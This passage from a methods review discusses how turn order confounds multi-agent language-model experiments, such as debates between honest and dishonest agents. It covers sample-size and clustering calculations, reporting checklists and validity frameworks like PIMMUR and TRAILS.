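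| Agent | Speaks at the honest agent's times | Speaks at the dishonest agent's times |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 64% | 46% |
| Dishonest | 54% | 36% |

Changing only honesty moves the win rate by 10 points, changing only timing moves it by 18, and changing both moves it by 28. The two effects add up exactly because honesty and timing don't interact in this example. Imposed timing may have a different effect from chosen timing, since speaking up unprompted can itself look like confidence or candour.

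Skipping the second experiment and comparing honest and dishonest agents that happened to speak first can show an effect of honesty that doesn't exist. Suppose neither honesty nor turn order affects who wins. Against a common opponent, every agent wins 70% of games when it holds strong evidence and 30% when it holds weak evidence, and each happens half the time. The honest agent always speaks first, while the dishonest one speaks first only when its evidence is strong. Among first speakers, the honest agent then wins 50% of its games and the dishonest one wins 70%, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in evidence.

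The mirrored debates of Xu and colleagues don't have this problem, because the experimenters set the turn order. The total effect in those debates is also the effect of turn order, whereas here turn order is a step through which honesty can affect winning.

### How many games it takes

Near a win rate of 50%, a study that compares two sets of independent games needs about 392 games in each set to detect a ten-point gap:

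$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} = 392.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The 0.25 is the variance of a single game's result when an agent wins half its games. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many games.

Crossing the trait with the seat requires no extra games. The same 784 games, split into four groups of 196, can test both honesty and turn order, because every game counts towards both comparisons. The interaction is harder to detect because it is the difference between two gaps, each measured on half of the games, so its variance is four times that of either comparison. Detecting a ten-point interaction, such as honesty adding 15 points in one seat and five in the other, takes about 3,136 games.

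Real experiments are often much smaller. Casey and colleagues played 49 games in each condition of their steering experiment, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. That sample was big enough to detect the large drop in how often Qwen got a private room, but too small to detect most plausible seat effects.

The calculation also assumes that each game is a separate piece of evidence. Agents in the same debate clearly aren't separate, and Batra and colleagues measured by how much. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right, then three agents are worth

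$$\frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, twelve rounds of debate left the three of them worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. Three verdicts from one long debate are thus barely more evidence than one, and the debate should count as a single observation.

The same reasoning applies to repeated games on one question. If each question gets $m$ games whose results correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of games is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 questions, 20 games on each and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 games carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. Playing 40 games on each question raises the effective number only to 63, while using 40 questions with 20 games each raises it to 119. This is why 369 judges couldn't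 make up for having only four detective stories.

Playing every question in both orders cancels out question difficulty in the comparison. The number of questions still matters, because the effect of turn order may vary from one question to the next.

A simple way to get accurate error margins is to recompute the result many times from random draws of whole units, which keeps related observations together. Batra and colleagues draw whole questions, Li and colleagues draw whole games, and Lorè and colleagues draw whole pairs of players. Lorè and colleagues observed 344,898 transitions from one round to the next, but these came from 19,161 pairs, and the number of pairs determines how precise the result is.

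### What to report

A reader can judge whether turn order affected a result if the researchers report:

- which orders they ran, how often they ran each, and how they assigned agents to seats;
- each agent's result in each seat, and the number of games behind it;
- how often the first seat wins when copies of one agent play each other;
- what each agent could see before its turn, in what order the software pasted it, and under what names;
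- response times and missed deadlines, if the game didn't wait;
- draws, unfinished games and replies that the software couldn't read;
- the unit they treated as independent.

Results from identical copies are especially useful because the agents' traits can't explain a gap between the seats. They also provide a baseline for judging a first mover's win rate.

Researchers can also record what they expect before running an experiment. *Legal Is Not Good* predicted that the first seat in its strategy game would win 45% to 60% of the time, and played its head-to-head pairings from both seats. Recording a prediction makes it harder to explain away an awkward seat effect, or to find one by searching the data until something appears.

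### Turn order in wider validity checks

Two recent proposals describe checks for simulations that use groups of language models to represent human societies. One barely discusses turn order, and some of its advice conflicts with the controls above. The other explicitly names turn order.

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep memories, receive minimal steering and not know what the experiment is testing, and that researchers should compare the results with real human data. Only three of the 34 studies they could assess met all six conditions.

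Two of these conditions, minimal steering and unawareness, matter for turn order. A prompt that explains who benefits from the order violates minimal steering, as when Liang and Xu told their negotiators that the proposer gets the larger share. Unawareness matters because an agent that recognises an experiment on first offers may act out the textbook result.

Only the rule on interaction conflicts with using a fixed opening statement. It requires agents to respond to what other agents actually do, so text supplied by the researcher violates it. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used a round-table discussion instead of a prompt stating how many peers had chosen each answer, and the models followed the crowd much less. But the discussion may have made the peers' opinions harder to work out, in which case following them less would be reasonable. In another test, on whether agents' friendships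 form the patterns that a social theory predicts, enforcing only the interaction rule changed almost nothing.

The conflict matters less than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues intend the principles for claims about human society and accept simplified designs for isolating a cause. Researchers can use a fixed opening to test whether an anchor works, but they need free conversation to measure how often agents would produce such an anchor themselves.

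*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRAILS, a catalogue of choices to vary. It separates changes to a simulation's design from changes to how the software presents the same design to the models, and lists turn order under both.

That double listing matches the difference between a turn order effect and a context position effect. Changing who speaks first in a sequential protocol changes the design, so a result that depends on the sequence may be real but limited to that sequence. When statements are simultaneous, changing the order in which the software pastes them changes only the presentation, so a result that depends on that order is an artefact.

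TRAILS includes an audit card that sorts claims into four classes. For example, the claim that honest agents win more would be robust if honest agents led from every seat, and limited in scope if they led only when they went first. The claim would depend on the implementation if the lead disappeared when the software pasted the statements in another order, and the result would be inconclusive if there were too few games to tell.

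An audit of turn order is worth repeating on several models, because one model's result may not hold for another. Ye and colleagues wrote the same personality description for players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as prose, as a list and as a table. Changing the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about one. Their examples didn't test turn order, but models may differ in their sensitivity to that too.

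Testing one agent alone doesn't reliably show whether turn order will affect a group. The companion study *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that interaction between agents can amplify or dampen a model's sensitivity to presentation, depending on the model and on what changes. A group's result could therefore depend on input order even if the model ignores that order when it works alone.
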